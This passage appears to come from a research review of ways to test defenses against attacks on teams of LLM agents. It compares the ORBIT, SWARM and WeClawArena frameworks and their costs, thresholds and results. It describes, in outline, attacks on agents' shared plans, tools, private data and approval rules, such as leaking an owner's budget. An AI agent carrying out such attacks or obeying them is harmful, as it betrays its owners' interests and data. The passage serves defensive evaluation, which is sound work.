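The full test would be expensive but possible. A batch of 50 runs in ORBIT, each with four software faults and a monitor, cost Hagag and colleagues $40.76. At that price, 450 runs in each of the 64 cells would cost about $23,500, and a task-by-task comparison with 145 runs per cell would cost about $7,600. For comparison, the whole ORBIT study cost nearly $8,000. Larger groups would cost more because each extra agent adds to the text being read and written.

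### What existing tools offer

ORBIT comes closest to the test described here. Researchers can change the communication graph, the agents' memory, the attack and the defense separately, and run each setting with and without an attacker. Some of its tasks, such as scheduling hospital patients or meetings, also measure coordination directly. The software calculates the best possible schedule and compares the team's schedule with it, so no language model has to judge the result. The score, called regret, is the share of the possible reward that the team misses. If the best schedule is worth 100 points and the team's is worth 85, regret is 15%.

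ORBIT does not include random blocking among its four defenses, but its design lets researchers add new ones without rewriting the rest. Its attacks follow fixed scripts, which Hagag and colleagues acknowledge probably makes the defenses look better than they would against an attacker who adapts.

SWARM, a simulation framework that Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe, plots a frontier between welfare and toxicity. Welfare is what the agents gain from dealing with one another. Toxicity is the average estimated chance that an accepted interaction is harmful. One of its safety rules, a circuit breaker, freezes an agent whose recent toxicity passes a threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter:

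| Threshold | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 | 109 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 144 |
| 0.65 | 0.327 | 147 |
| 0.80 | 0.327 | 147 |

The strictest setting had the lowest welfare and the highest toxicity. The frontier consists of the 0.35 setting, which had the lowest toxicity, and the two loosest settings, which tied for the highest welfare. Moving from the loosest settings to 0.35 reduced welfare by about a quarter and toxicity slightly.

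Aiersilan and Savitt also report that strict rules cut welfare by 40% and left toxicity unchanged. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, because the strict scenario had different payoffs and seven agents instead of five, including an openly hostile one. Toxicity also covers only accepted interactions, so strict rules can halve the total harm by halving the number of interactions, without changing toxicity.

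Most of SWARM's agents follow fixed scripts and don't respond to incentives. When the researchers charged agents for the harm they caused, welfare fell from 262 to −68 and toxicity stayed at 0.315. In a separate test with language models, agents with safety instructions scored slightly higher on toxicity because the scoring program treated their cautious wording as less cooperative. A trade-off measured this way could partly reflect how the agents write.

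*WeClawArena* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers agents with different owners, the setting where the finer filters are hardest to use. Its 124 tasks include bargaining, booking travel and reviewing code, and each agent can see only its own user's files and the messages other agents send it. Every task has one harmless version and four attacked versions, making 620 versions in all, which suits a task-by-task comparison. The attacks target the shared plan, the security of tools and evidence, private information, or the rules on who may approve what.

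The benchmark scores task success and attack success separately because a team can finish a booking and still leak its owner's maximum budget. It counts an attack as successful only if a language-model judge finds that harm occurred and that the evidence links it to the attack.

Wang and colleagues have so far used the benchmark to compare models, not filters. All messages pass through a central gateway that records them, which would be a convenient place to add a filter or random blocking. Low success rates could make the effect of a filter hard to measure, because a team that nearly always fails has few successes to lose. The best model completed 83% of the travel tasks but only 34% of the software tasks, counting harmless and attacked versions together, and several models completed fewer than 10% of the software tasks.
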